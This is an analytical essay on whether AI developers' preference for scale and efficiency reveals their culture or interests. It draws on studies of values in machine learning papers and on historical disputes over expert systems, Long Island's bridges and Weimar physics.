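# Do AI research priorities such as scale and efficiency reveal the culture of AI developers?

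## The claim and the steps it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have for years favoured larger models, larger training datasets and greater efficiency. Some critics argue that this preference is cultural and expresses the values and interests of the people who build the systems, who are generally wealthy and mostly men. Others answer that developers build large models because large models work. Much of the dispute depends on a few words that both sides use loosely.

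### Models, scale and efficiency

A modern AI model computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters. Developers set them through training rather than by hand. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The examples are the training data, which developers of text models count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train the model or to run it afterwards. Scale covers parameters, data and compute. Engineers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's error from these three quantities.

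Current models are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which much of the network is divided into separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi uses about 104 billion of its parameters (roughly 4%) for each token, and DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion (roughly 3%). The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a model needs per token.

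Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with scoring rules. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.7% on a benchmark of programming tasks, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It presents both this score and the model's size as achievements, describing the model as "3T-class" (about three trillion parameters), and promises "stable, predictable returns" from each addition of training compute.

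Efficiency means getting a given result from less of some resource, so the word is vague unless the writer names the resource. On a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek's model needs 27% of the compute per token that its predecessor needed, and 10% of the memory for storing what it has already processed. Neither figure measures the data, electricity or money used in training. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) groups seven meanings under efficiency: data, energy, labels, memory, cost, speed and training time.

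### Values, interests and culture

Birhane and colleagues use a definition from philosophy of science, in which a value is a property that people consider desirable for a given kind of thing. For example, speed is a value in an antelope, and accuracy, fairness and low cost are values in a model. An interest is what a group stands to gain or lose, whether or not its members think about it. Culture is the set of beliefs, habits and standards that members of a group share and pass on.

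A claim about AI developers' interests is different from a claim about their culture, though critics often treat the two as interchangeable. Firms with large data centres could gain when the best models run only in large data centres, even if every engineer at those firms found large models tedious, and engineers could admire size even if their admiration cost their employers money. Company accounts and market shares are evidence about interests. To learn about the culture, one would need to know what engineers say to each other, teach newcomers and reward. Birhane and colleagues are making a claim about interests when they conclude that the field's leading values "centralize power", meaning that those values mostly benefit people who are already powerful.

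*Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) adopts the philosopher Ward's distinction between the ways a value can relate to a choice. The value can be a cause of the choice, a good that the choice affects, or a reason for the choice. Ward also separates the reason that motivates a person from the reason that would justify the act. In Ward's example, a politician who owns a nursing-home company votes for more generous health benefits for the elderly. Money motivates him, but he justifies the vote by citing inequality in health care, which may be a perfectly good reason. Similarly, an AI company could profit from large models and also be right that they are better.

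### The five steps

A cultural inference draws a conclusion about a group's culture or interests from one of its technical preferences. The full inference has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The field prizes a property.** Papers, prizes, funding decisions and product announcements can all show this, as long as they show approval and not merely use. A haulage firm can run large lorries without any fondness for them. The sample matters as well, since one company's announcement does not speak for a field.

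2. **The task did not force that preference, because a workable alternative existed.** This calls for a technical comparison with another method, available at the time, that did the same job about as well at a similar cost.

3. **A particular group's interests or outlook favour the property.** For interests, the evidence is who earns, saves or gains position. For an outlook, it is surveys, interviews and writings. Either way there has to be a comparison with people outside the group, because a property that suits everybody points to nobody.

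4. **That interest or outlook caused the preference.** A match between what a group wants and what it builds is only a correlation. Better evidence would be a preference that shifts when funding or staff change, groups with different interests that face the same task and choose differently, or records of how people made the decision.

5. **The preference is therefore evidence about the group's culture.** For this the preference must be more likely if the group has the culture than if it lacks it. Writing E for the preference and C for the culture, what counts is the ratio P(E | C) / P(E | not C). If competent engineers of any outlook would have built large models, the ratio is close to 1 and the models reveal nothing about outlook.

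Step 2 is hard to settle. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) point out that deep learning, the family of methods behind today's large models, typically needs a lot of data to do well, and that older methods such as support vector machines can often do better on small datasets. So alternatives existed for some jobs, though this does not show that one existed for a general-purpose assistant. Dotan and Milli also argue that the rise of deep learning led researchers to compare methods where data and compute were plentiful, which is where deep learning does best. If so, the task was itself partly a choice, and someone who replies that the task required scale has to explain why it was the right task. The critic has to name a different task that was worth doing and say what the field would have given up by doing it.

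Step 4 is true but uninformative if it claims only that values helped cause a research priority. As Sterkenburg reports, Ward points out that values influence the decision to take up almost any research project, and are therefore among the causes of everything later in the project. To be informative, step 4 has to name a particular interest or belief and explain why the field would have chosen differently without it. Birhane and colleagues mention several candidates, only some of which are cultural: the personal preferences of researchers and reviewers, earlier work in science and engineering, the interests of universities, funders and companies, and wider systems of oppression.

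The conclusion can still be true if one of the steps fails. AI developers might admire size for its own sake even if size were also technically necessary. The size of their models would then be poor evidence of that admiration, and a critic would need other evidence, such as interviews.

### A worked example

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give a short example of this claim in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a paper mainly about regulation. They argue that governments should not wait for strong evidence of harm before requiring AI companies to disclose more, partly because the existing evidence is biased. Section 2.5, on the culture and values of AI researchers, is part of that argument.

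Casper and colleagues begin with AI researchers themselves, who they say do not represent the world demographically, tend to be much wealthier and more privileged than most people, and tend to benefit from new technology. They cite sources only for the first point. They then ask, in large type, "Is the AI research community prepared to put people over profit and performance?" Next they cite Birhane and colleagues' count of the values in 100 influential papers, where performance far outweighs ethical principles and user rights. They conclude that the community "may be systematically predisposed" to produce evidence that plays up AI's benefits relative to its harms.

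The count is a reasonable argument for step 1. The remarks on wealth and privilege partly support step 3. They make it plausible that researchers gain from technology in general, but they don't show that researchers gain from performance at the expense of, say, privacy. Casper and colleagues don't address step 2. They don't ask whether papers in a technical field would be mostly about performance no matter who wrote them, and they offer no count from another discipline, such as structural engineering, for comparison. They assume step 4, presenting the demographics and the count together and leaving the reader to infer the link.

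The conclusion's "may be predisposed", however, is a weak form of step 5, and the policy argument arguably needs nothing stronger. If published research leans towards benefits, a regulator who relies on it will be misled whether the lean comes from the researchers' culture, their employers or the nature of the work. Steps 2 and 4 are needed only to attribute the lean to culture.

Two neighbouring passages in the same paper come closer to filling the gaps. The first concerns money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. That gives step 4 a possible cause, but the cause is a financial interest, not culture. The second concerns fairness research. Western discussions of fairness often centre on race and gender, whereas in India caste, religion and 22 official languages matter too, and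 researchers have argued on this basis that the AI community is likely to neglect Indian problems. This inference is better supported because there were visibly other kinds of disadvantage to study, and because it compares places where people's experience differs. Section 2.5 offers no similar alternative or comparison for performance.

### Values inside and outside research

A defender of the field might object as early as step 1, arguing that researchers in every science want accurate and general results, so we can't infer who AI researchers are from the fact that they want them too. This objection draws on an old distinction in philosophy of science between values internal to research, usually called "cognitive" or "epistemic", and social values such as equality or profit.

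The standard list of internal values comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. His *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) names five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for new research. He thought them indispensable, but also imprecise and liable to conflict. Copernicus's astronomy, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Whether it was simpler depended on the measure. Predicting a planet's position took about as much labour in either system, but to explain the rough pattern of the planets' motions, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two. Efficiency also depends on the measure. DeepSeek's newer model has more active parameters than its predecessor but needs far less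 compute per token on long texts.

Kuhn's criteria leave room for judgment, but that alone does not make them political. The philosopher Helen Longino took the argument further in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), asking whether the traditional values are purely cognitive, that is, whether they lead to truth. She compared them with a rival list that she drew from feminist work on science. Her list shares accuracy with Kuhn's and adds, among other things, novelty, variety in the kinds of thing a theory recognises, usefulness for human needs, and the diffusion of power.

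Economists, for example, have often kept their models simple by treating a household as a single actor and assuming that the head's interests are everyone's interests. This leaves out any conflict between husbands and wives. If a more complex theory fits the data equally well, simplicity is a reason to reject it only if simple theories are more likely to be true. That depends on whether the world is simple, which nobody has shown. Longino argued that insisting on simplicity anyway lets a social arrangement shape the theory while appearing to be a matter of method, but she thought the political effect of simplicity depends on the setting.

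The diffusion of power, as a standard for judging research, favours work that does not need expensive equipment or rare expertise. By that standard, a model that only a few companies can afford to train has a defect, however accurate it is. This rival standard supports step 2 because it shows that people could reasonably judge the same work differently, but it does not show that a smaller model would have been adequate.

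Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, applies Longino's argument to machine learning. A learning algorithm also goes beyond its data, so its designers need further criteria, and Johnson holds that these bring in social values. Sterkenburg replies that some arguments of this type are "too quick" because many design choices have real epistemic grounds, though he agrees that putting those grounds into practice always brings in other judgments. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely, as two people might legitimately differ over what they care about in life. This objection is fair for accuracy but has less force for scale, which is not on Kuhn's list. Scale is at best a means to accuracy or scope, and whether it is a good means is an engineering question, so the cultural claim has to be that developers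 value scale beyond its usefulness.

Longino also describes how a social value could shape research without anyone intending it. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science* she argues that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions, and that criticism from people with other viewpoints exposes the bad ones. An assumption that everyone in a community shares does not receive that criticism. Demographic evidence is therefore useful in a way that Casper and colleagues do not spell out, because people with similar backgrounds may have trouble noticing what they all take for granted. Someone would still have to show that enthusiasm for scale is such an assumption, since developers test it every time they train a larger model.

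Longino also did not think one could infer a group's character from the values it prefers. She rejected the idea that her alternative list expressed a feminine way of seeing the world, because there was no evidence that women are inclined to think that way and many scientists who were not feminists endorsed items on the list. She found no better support for the idea that outsiders in general prefer such values. She proposed instead examining how a value serves a particular aim. For large models, the aim might be higher accuracy or a lead that competitors cannot afford to close, and one can investigate either without first establishing what AI engineers are like.

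## Earlier disputes over reading culture from technical work

Scholars were reading culture from technical work decades before large language models existed. Three of these attempts drew enough criticism to be instructive: an anthropologist's study of AI laboratories, based on watching their members at work; a story about low bridges near New York City; and a claim that German culture after the First World War changed how physicists thought about causes.

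### Forsythe among the builders of expert systems

From the 1970s through the 1980s, the most commercially successful AI programs were expert systems, which imitated the judgement of a specialist in a narrow field. *AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (2025) gives the examples of MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, and XCON, which configured computer systems. An expert system's knowledge base held facts and rules, and many of the rules took the form "if this, then that". *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule for cutting production by a set amount when profits fall below a threshold. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to the facts of a case, added any conclusions to those facts, and repeated this until it reached an answer. People had to supply the rules, since these systems did not learn patterns from data.

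Knowledge engineers were usually graduate students, according to Roy in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, and they sat face to face with an expert, slowly turning complicated reasoning into simple rules. Fox, in *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering*, described stating knowledge explicitly in facts and rules as the field's central ideal. Expectations exceeded results, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) complained in *Expert Systems* that the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" had helped to inflate those expectations.

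The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. One of her early collaborators was Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who had helped create MYCIN. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*, Forsythe and Buchanan (1989) described pitfalls they had seen when engineers questioned experts, some in interviewing technique and others in the engineers' concepts.

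Forsythe also asked the engineers about their own jobs, and reports in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that they used the word "work" very selectively. They counted building systems as work but excluded much of what filled their days, such as meetings, correspondence and keeping the laboratory running. Forsythe called such omissions "deletions" and argued that the engineers carried the same habit into their study of experts. They recorded how an expert reasoned through a problem and left out much of what the expert did all day.

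The engineers' idea of knowledge was similarly narrow. In Roy's summary of Forsythe's findings, they thought the nature of knowledge was obvious. They saw it as a set of universal rules in an expert's head, which a novice lacked. They therefore relied on interviews, which bring out only what an expert can consciously state. Most systems drew on a single expert, whom the engineers took to represent the whole field. Social scientists, whom Forsythe used for comparison, think that people rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. They also think that some knowledge belongs to an organisation and that much knowledge is local, so they watch people at work and compare what they do with what they say they do. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine learning researchers use the word "expert", describes the view Forsythe criticised as treating knowledge as a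 discrete thing to extract from a source.

Forsythe thought these beliefs were partly to blame for a well-known weakness of expert systems, which did well inside their domain but failed abruptly just outside it. People in the field called this falling off the "knowledge cliff", and the builders regarded it as a purely technical problem. Suppose a specialist always telephones the ward before trusting an odd laboratory result. The specialist might not think of the call as medical knowledge, and an engineer looking for rules of diagnosis might not ask about it. The finished program would then accept the odd result without checking it.

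This argument is better supported than most of its kind because Forsythe heard the engineers state their beliefs and saw them conduct the interviews, so she did not have to guess the beliefs from their programs. She could also point to an alternative, watching the experts at work. Later experience in ordinary software development suggests that this takes little time. In *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), developers who built software for maritime surveyors reported that even a few days of observation gave insights that could have saved many hours of programming. However, that saving does not show that observation would have kept expert systems from failing abruptly at the limits of their knowledge.

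The link between the engineers' beliefs and the failures is the weaker part of the argument. Dazeley and Kang (2004), in *Detecting the Knowledge Frontier*, give an engineer's explanation that nobody can put in all the knowledge a system might need. On that view, even a team of anthropologists would have built a brittle system. They proposed a program that warns the user when a case lies outside its knowledge. In a preliminary test with a simulated expert and random data, it showed potential to predict almost every error and rarely warned about a correct answer. Both explanations can be partly true, and fieldwork alone could not settle how much of the brittleness came from the engineers' outlook. That would require building two systems for the same field, one from interviews and one from observation, and trying both on unfamiliar cases.

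Roy, writing as a student at MIT, suggests that Forsythe may have had the causation backwards. An expert system accepted only formal rules, so people who spent their days writing rules for it came to think of knowledge as rules. Roy adds that AI researchers outside expert systems took a broader view. Randall Davis and colleagues, for example, had written that any way of representing knowledge leaves things out and favours some inferences over others. If Roy is right, Forsythe's evidence applies to people who used a particular tool, and much less to AI researchers in general.

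That is a serious objection, but it has two gaps. First, Davis's article appeared in 1993, the same year as Forsythe's main papers, so it does not show what the engineers could have read in the 1980s. Second, building systems out of rules was itself a choice. Fox's description suggests that rules were an ideal for the field as well as a constraint on it.

Forsythe's choice of comparison group is also open to question. Knowledge engineers and social scientists might disagree about knowledge because their jobs differ, since engineers have to deliver a program that runs and social scientists a description. Comparing the engineers with people of another background who were building the same kind of system would have been more informative.

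James Fleck responded to Forsythe's work in *Knowing Engineers?* (1994), and she replied with "STS (Re)constructs Anthropology" (STS is science and technology studies). AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a summary of her collected essays, finds the exchange illuminating because it shows her as an openly critical scholar, and suggests that Fleck's claims about her writing may have spurred the essays that follow in the book. One of these examines a computer system that explained migraine to patients. Its designers wanted to give patients more control, but according to Forsythe they built in doctors' assumptions about what patients needed to know. As in the laboratories, she traced assumptions from the people who held them to a specific product.

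### The bridges of Long Island

The political theorist Langdon Winner took his best-known example, in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), from the parkways that Robert Moses, New York's most powerful planner, built on Long Island from the 1920s. Many of the overpasses were very low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were about twelve feet tall. Winner wrote that Moses chose the height to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them. White families with cars could still drive to Jones Beach, the seaside park that Moses had created. Winner had no direct access to Moses and relied on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, for which one of Moses's aides was a source. In Winner's account, the bridges continued to enforce a social prejudice for as long as they stood.

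The story became a standard illustration of how politics can be built into technology. The sociologist Bernward Joerges checked it in "Do Politics Have Artefacts?" (1999) and pointed out that the parkways were closed to buses and lorries anyway, so Moses did not need low bridges to exclude them. Low bridges were common on American parkways, higher ones cost more, and there were other roads to the beach. In the same issue of the journal, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. Without defending Moses's views on race, Joerges argued that the bridges are poor evidence of them, since a planner without any prejudice could have built much the same thing.

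In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on older parkways north of the city. Moses's bridges averaged about 108 inches, compared with roughly 122 and 123 on two of the older roads. The ban on buses explains why parkway bridges in general were low, but not why Moses's were lower than others, so the comparison revives some of the suspicion about him. Even so, a bus twelve feet (144 inches) tall would not have fitted under the average bridge on any of these roads.

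An unequal result can also come from the rules around a technology. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of anthropology, describes an irrigation scheme that Bryan Pfaffenberger studied in the 1980s. Settlers at the top of the system overused the water and left too little for the peasants at the bottom. The engineers' layout made this possible, but it was only partly to blame, because the scheme also lacked the procedures for sharing water that people in the area had long followed. Similarly, on Long Island, the ban on buses caused much of the exclusion that Winner attributed to the low bridges.

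Another example in Winner's article does not depend on anyone's secret motive. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000 and suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner saw this as part of a long-standing pattern in which university research served growers who were already large, not as a plot. Joerges's objections to the bridge story do not apply to this claim about interests. But the figures alone do not show that the growers' interests caused the research, because a machine that picks tomatoes more cheaply would have appealed to engineers with no stake in who owned the farms.

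### Weimar physics and causality

In his 1971 article "Weimar Culture, Causality, and Quantum Theory, 1918–1927", the historian Paul Forman tried to show that culture had influenced physical theory itself. Causality in this debate means roughly that the present state of a physical system determines its later states. Physicists developed quantum mechanics from 1925 onwards, and its standard reading, the Copenhagen interpretation, abandons causality in this sense. The theory gives the probability that an atom will emit light in the next second, but nothing in the atom's present state determines whether it will.

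Forman argued that physicists in Germany had started to give up causality before quantum mechanics gave them a reason to. After the defeat of 1918, much of the educated public turned against mechanistic science. Oswald Spengler's bestseller *The Decline of the West* contrasted living destiny with dead causality. Physicists had lost prestige, and Forman thought they adapted to what he called a "hostile intellectual environment" (quoted in *Between understanding and control*, 2023). He collected lectures in which physicists and mathematicians took up the public's language, and he named several who renounced strict causality in the years before 1925. His case depends on the public mood changing first, the physicists' beliefs second and the theory last.

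One reply, made by John Hendry in 1980, is that Forman neglected the technical reasons for doubting causality. Physicists had described radioactive decay statistically since the early years of the century. Einstein's 1916 theory of how atoms emit light gave only the probability of an emission, which troubled him. By the early 1920s the existing quantum theory was failing on atoms as simple as helium. Even a physicist who had never read Spengler therefore had grounds for thinking that some basic assumption would have to be abandoned.

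Physicists outside Germany also moved away from strict causality. In 1924 Niels Bohr, a Dane, Hendrik Kramers, who was Dutch, and John Slater, an American, proposed a theory in Copenhagen in which energy was conserved only on average. Franz Exner, in Vienna, had doubted strict causality before the First World War, and so before the Weimar Republic existed. Einstein and Max Planck lived in Berlin throughout the 1920s but remained attached to causality. These cases don't rule out the influence of Weimar culture on particular German physicists, but together they make it hard to treat that influence as the main cause.

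Forman has a better argument on whether physicists had an alternative to giving up causality. In 1927 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed that waves guide particles along definite paths, and in 1952 David Bohm showed that a theory of this type could reproduce the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics. The experiments therefore did not force anyone to give up causality, so taste, philosophy and social pressure could have influenced the choice. *Louis de Broglie und die Quantenmechanik*, a German study of de Broglie's work, finds Forman's claims overstated and his use of the word "causality" often careless, but accepts that he showed a real cultural influence on how the Copenhagen interpretation arose and prevailed. This claim about how physicists interpreted the theory is easier to defend than the idea that Weimar culture produced the equations.

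The chemist Jay Labinger (1995) drew a related distinction in a general complaint about cultural studies of science, published in *Science as Culture*. Chemists separate the speed and route of a reaction from its end state, which depends on the ingredients and the conditions. Labinger suggests that we can learn a great deal from social studies about the routes science takes, but little about where it ends up. He also points out that scientists can reopen a controversy when they get better instruments, whereas nobody can refight Waterloo. Showing that scientists could once have taken a different route does not prove that it would have led to a different result. On this view, Weimar culture could have brought German physicists to an acausal theory a few years early without affecting where physics ended up.

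The analogy has a limit, since an early choice between approaches can matter if nobody goes back to explore the alternative. Few physicists worked on de Broglie's approach between 1927 and 1952. With expert systems, however, AI researchers did change course. Knowledge engineers favoured explicit rules, but even if that preference was cultural, most of the field turned to learning from data after repeated failures.

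### Explaining science by interests

Sociologists of science have argued about whether explanations of this kind are legitimate. In the 1970s, several of them explained scientists' beliefs by their social interests. Donald MacKenzie studied a dispute among British statisticians over how to measure the association between two yes-or-no traits, such as vaccination and survival. He connected Karl Pearson's preferred measure to Pearson's commitment to eugenics, because eugenicists needed a way to compare the strength of heredity across traits.

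Steve Woolgar, later a critic of the bridge story, attacked this style of explanation in "Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science" (1981). He objected that sociologists treated scientific facts as things people construct through argument, but treated interests as plain facts that lay behind the argument. An analyst can nearly always find some interest that fits a belief. Woolgar proposed studying how scientists and sociologists appeal to interests to make their accounts persuasive.

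Barry Barnes and MacKenzie replied in the same volume of the journal. Barnes argued that describing how people change their culture does not explain why they change it in one direction rather than another, and that their goals and interests help explain this. MacKenzie defended claims about interests as historical hypotheses, which evidence can support or undermine. The disagreement persisted, and *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* notes that the principle of explaining scientific knowledge by social causes was never as widely accepted as the other principles of the sociology of scientific knowledge.

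Labinger raises a difficulty for Barnes's side. If shared interests explain why scientists agree, they should also lead literary critics to agree, yet scientific controversies end in agreement far more often than literary ones. Either scientists are unusually willing to conform, which the sociologists deny, or the natural world limits what scientists can keep believing.

MacKenzie's position seems the most usable, provided that whoever names an interest also says what would count against it. An AI company has an interest in models too large for rivals to afford to train, but also in small models, which are cheaper to run. A critic who cites whichever interest fits the model the company built hasn't explained the company's choice. The critic has to say in advance which interest should prevail, and under what conditions.

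In 2009 Sunny Auyang, who has written on the philosophy of engineering, made a similar complaint about scholars who call science and technology social constructions because they involve many assumptions. Auyang called this a truism, since nobody can think without concepts and assumptions. What matters is which assumptions engineers make. Forsythe's work largely meets this objection, because she named the assumption that expertise consists of rules an expert can state and explained how it would lead an engineer to leave things out. The objection still applies to the bare claim that AI systems embody their makers' values.

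### Four tests for a cultural inference

These disputes suggest what evidence to ask for at different steps of the five-step argument that infers a culture from a preference for scale. One kind is direct observation, which allowed Forsythe to report what engineers believed. For large models, interviews or internal documents should date from when a team chose a model's size, because explanations given after a success will naturally credit that choice.

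Another lesson from these disputes is to check the facts of the case, including mundane ones. Buses were already banned from Long Island's parkways, which undermines much of Winner's story that Robert Moses built low bridges there to keep them out. In AI, a memory limit on the available chips or a fixed budget might explain a choice that looks like a matter of taste.

It can be difficult to judge whether there was a real alternative. Knowledge engineers could easily have watched experts at work. De Broglie's theory is a harder case because, although it existed in 1927, Bohm did not show until 1952 that it could match the standard theory. A smaller model that equals last year's large one is similarly weak evidence of an alternative if its builders depended on methods or training data that nobody had last year.

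Forman's critics used Bohr's circle in Copenhagen as a comparison group, and Campanella used the older parkways. The cases in such a group also have to be independent of each other. Kramers and Slater were working alongside Bohr, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be. AI developers in different countries read each other's papers and compete on the same benchmarks, so a shared preference for scale might reflect a common engineering problem or imitation.

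## What machine learning papers praise

AI researchers explain in their papers why their work was worth doing, so the papers are the easiest place to collect evidence of their priorities. Birhane and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count those explanations, and Casper and colleagues relied on it. The figures here come from the final 2022 version of Birhane and colleagues' paper. An earlier draft had lower figures, which still circulate.

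### How the counting worked

Birhane and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They chose papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 to avoid mistaking a brief fashion for a lasting priority. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences in total.

The team of six started with seven values from earlier work on ethical principles and user rights. They read ten papers sentence by sentence, looking for those seven and adding any other property that the authors presented as desirable, and discussed the labels until everyone agreed. They then went through the full set, adding values as they found them, and eventually checked each sentence for 75 values. They merged overlapping labels, such as accuracy and performance, and identified 59 values in the papers.

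In one of the sentences, the researchers wrote that their method improves on two existing kinds of method and "learns faster on a dozen NLP datasets" (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text). Birhane and colleagues give this as an example of efficiency because it presents speed as a good thing. They note that most sentences have more than one label. This one could also count as praise for performance, because the method "improves" on others, and for generalisation, because it does so on a dozen datasets. The researchers did not say in that sentence who needed a faster method or what for.

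The team also graded each paper on how well it connected its work to a need in society and how much it discussed possible harm.

To check consistency, pairs of annotators both labelled 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time when labelling sentences, which is less impressive than it sounds because most values are absent from most sentences. If two people each ticked a value in a random tenth of the sentences, they would agree 82% of the time, almost always because both had left it blank. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

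kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the values in each paper, kappa was 0.45, which Birhane and colleagues call moderate. It was higher for the grades, at 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for possible harm. The annotators also largely agreed on which values were most common, with their rankings scoring 0.80 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings. The overall ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any claim about the values in a given paper.

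### What the papers contained

Performance appeared in 96% of the 100 papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most (68%) did not mention any need in society, and another 17% named one without explaining how the work would help. Only 4% rigorously connected their work to such a need. Only one paper discussed possible harm, and one other mentioned it.

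These percentages measure how many papers express a value, not how much weight they give it. A paper counts under efficiency if it has even one sentence about speed. Broad categories also get higher percentages than narrow ones, and the team merged seven kinds of saving into efficiency. But merging can't explain the gap between technical and ethical values, because autonomy, justice and respect for persons would still total zero if merged.

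Size is not among the six leading values, which is a more serious limitation for the argument about scale. A paper can praise performance while objecting to the computing power it requires. One sentence counted under performance concerns neural architecture search, a way of having a computer design a model. It praises the method's results but objects that an earlier team needed 450 graphics processors for three to four days. The sample also ends in 2019, before OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020. The count is good evidence that the field valued accuracy and breadth, but it supports a preference for large models only if researchers already saw size as the way to achieve both.

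Choosing highly cited papers could also have affected the results. A paper that reports the best score on a benchmark attracts citations partly because later authors have to compare their own scores with it, so highly cited papers probably discuss performance more than a random sample would. Birhane and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that influential papers both reflect and shape the field's values. They don't claim that their percentages hold for machine learning papers in general.

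However, a random sample might not look very different on ethics. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. Only 77 (4%) were mainly about the social aspects of machine learning, so 100 papers drawn at random would include about four. Researchers who mainly study harm can also publish at other conferences, which neither count covers.

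### From counts to a claim about power

Birhane and colleagues needed more than the percentages to conclude that the leading values "centralize power". They asked how researchers define each value in practice, who benefits from that definition, and what other definition the researchers could have used.

For performance, they point out that researchers nearly always average correctness over individual predictions, with equal weight for each. Suppose that two models make one prediction for each of 1,000 people, 50 of whom belong to a minority:

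| | Correct for the majority (950 people) | Correct for the minority (50 people) | Average over people | Average over the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 60% | 94.2% | 78% |
| Model B | 94% | 90% | 93.8% | 92% |

Model A wins on the usual measure, although it fails two in five members of the minority. Model B would be well ahead if researchers averaged over the groups instead. Researchers who adopt the usual measure are therefore choosing whose errors matter, even if they never think of it as a choice.

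The arguments about performance, generalisation, novelty and efficiency are similar. Researchers usually measure performance on large existing datasets, which Birhane and colleagues say favours whoever can afford to obtain and process such data. To demonstrate generalisation, researchers test a model on several datasets but rarely explain why they chose them, and aiming for generalisation encourages them to build one model for every setting instead of different tools for different people. Novelty usually means a new technique. Researchers get little credit for pointing out that a popular dataset is harmful or unrealistic, so they keep using the same datasets for years. Birhane and colleagues argue that efficiency mostly helps those with large resources to scale up further.

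These arguments are good evidence that the leading values are not neutral, because each identifies a reasonable alternative. They are weaker evidence that these values centralize power, which Birhane and colleagues define to include neglecting the least advantaged as well as benefiting the powerful. The averaging rule can neglect the least advantaged without any company gaining from it. It is also the obvious way to average, and a researcher with no stake in the outcome would probably use it too. The argument about datasets comes closer to showing who gains, since collecting data costs money, but a free public dataset also lets a small laboratory compare its methods with a large one's.

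The agreement figures apply to the labels and grades, but Birhane and colleagues report no similar check on their judgements about who benefits. They are careful about the link with companies, writing that the influence of powerful organisations is "consistent with" the field's values and that others have argued for a causal connection.

The dates of the papers allow a rough test of that connection. Corporate ties to the papers nearly doubled between 2008/09 and 2018/19. If companies' interests had produced the praise for performance, the older papers should contain less of it. Birhane and colleagues leave comparisons between years to future work, but their totals limit how large the change could have been. Only four of the 100 papers did not praise performance, so if half of the sample came from 2008/09, at least 46 of those 50 papers (92%) praised it. Praise for performance was therefore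 nearly universal before most of the growth in corporate involvement. The same calculation for efficiency gives a minimum of 34 out of 50 (68%), so praise for efficiency could have become noticeably more common.

### Writing for reviewers

Researchers have a reason to praise what their reviewers like. Birhane and colleagues treat this as a strength of their method because the reviewers come from the same community. They think a paper shows what its authors believe that community values most. If so, the papers are good evidence of a shared standard that newcomers have to learn, which is part of a culture, but much weaker evidence of what individual researchers care about.

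Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025), in *Research Borderlands*, asked researchers how they write for different audiences. They surveyed 78 people, 66 of whom had adapted a paper for another research community. They then interviewed ten mostly senior researchers, who explained the changes between two or more versions of an introduction they had written. Nine of the ten said that moving a paper to another community meant presenting its contribution differently. One interviewee said that the writing affects whether "a paper with the same results gets accepted or not".

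These researchers praised different features of the same work, though their findings had not changed and presumably neither had their convictions. All ten worked across several fields, so they may adapt their writing more deliberately than someone who has written only for NeurIPS. But a specialist has even fewer chances to notice the convention. The interviews suggest that a count of values in papers measures what a community rewards, and that a researcher who cares about privacy or fairness could leave both out of an introduction.

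### Comparisons with other fields

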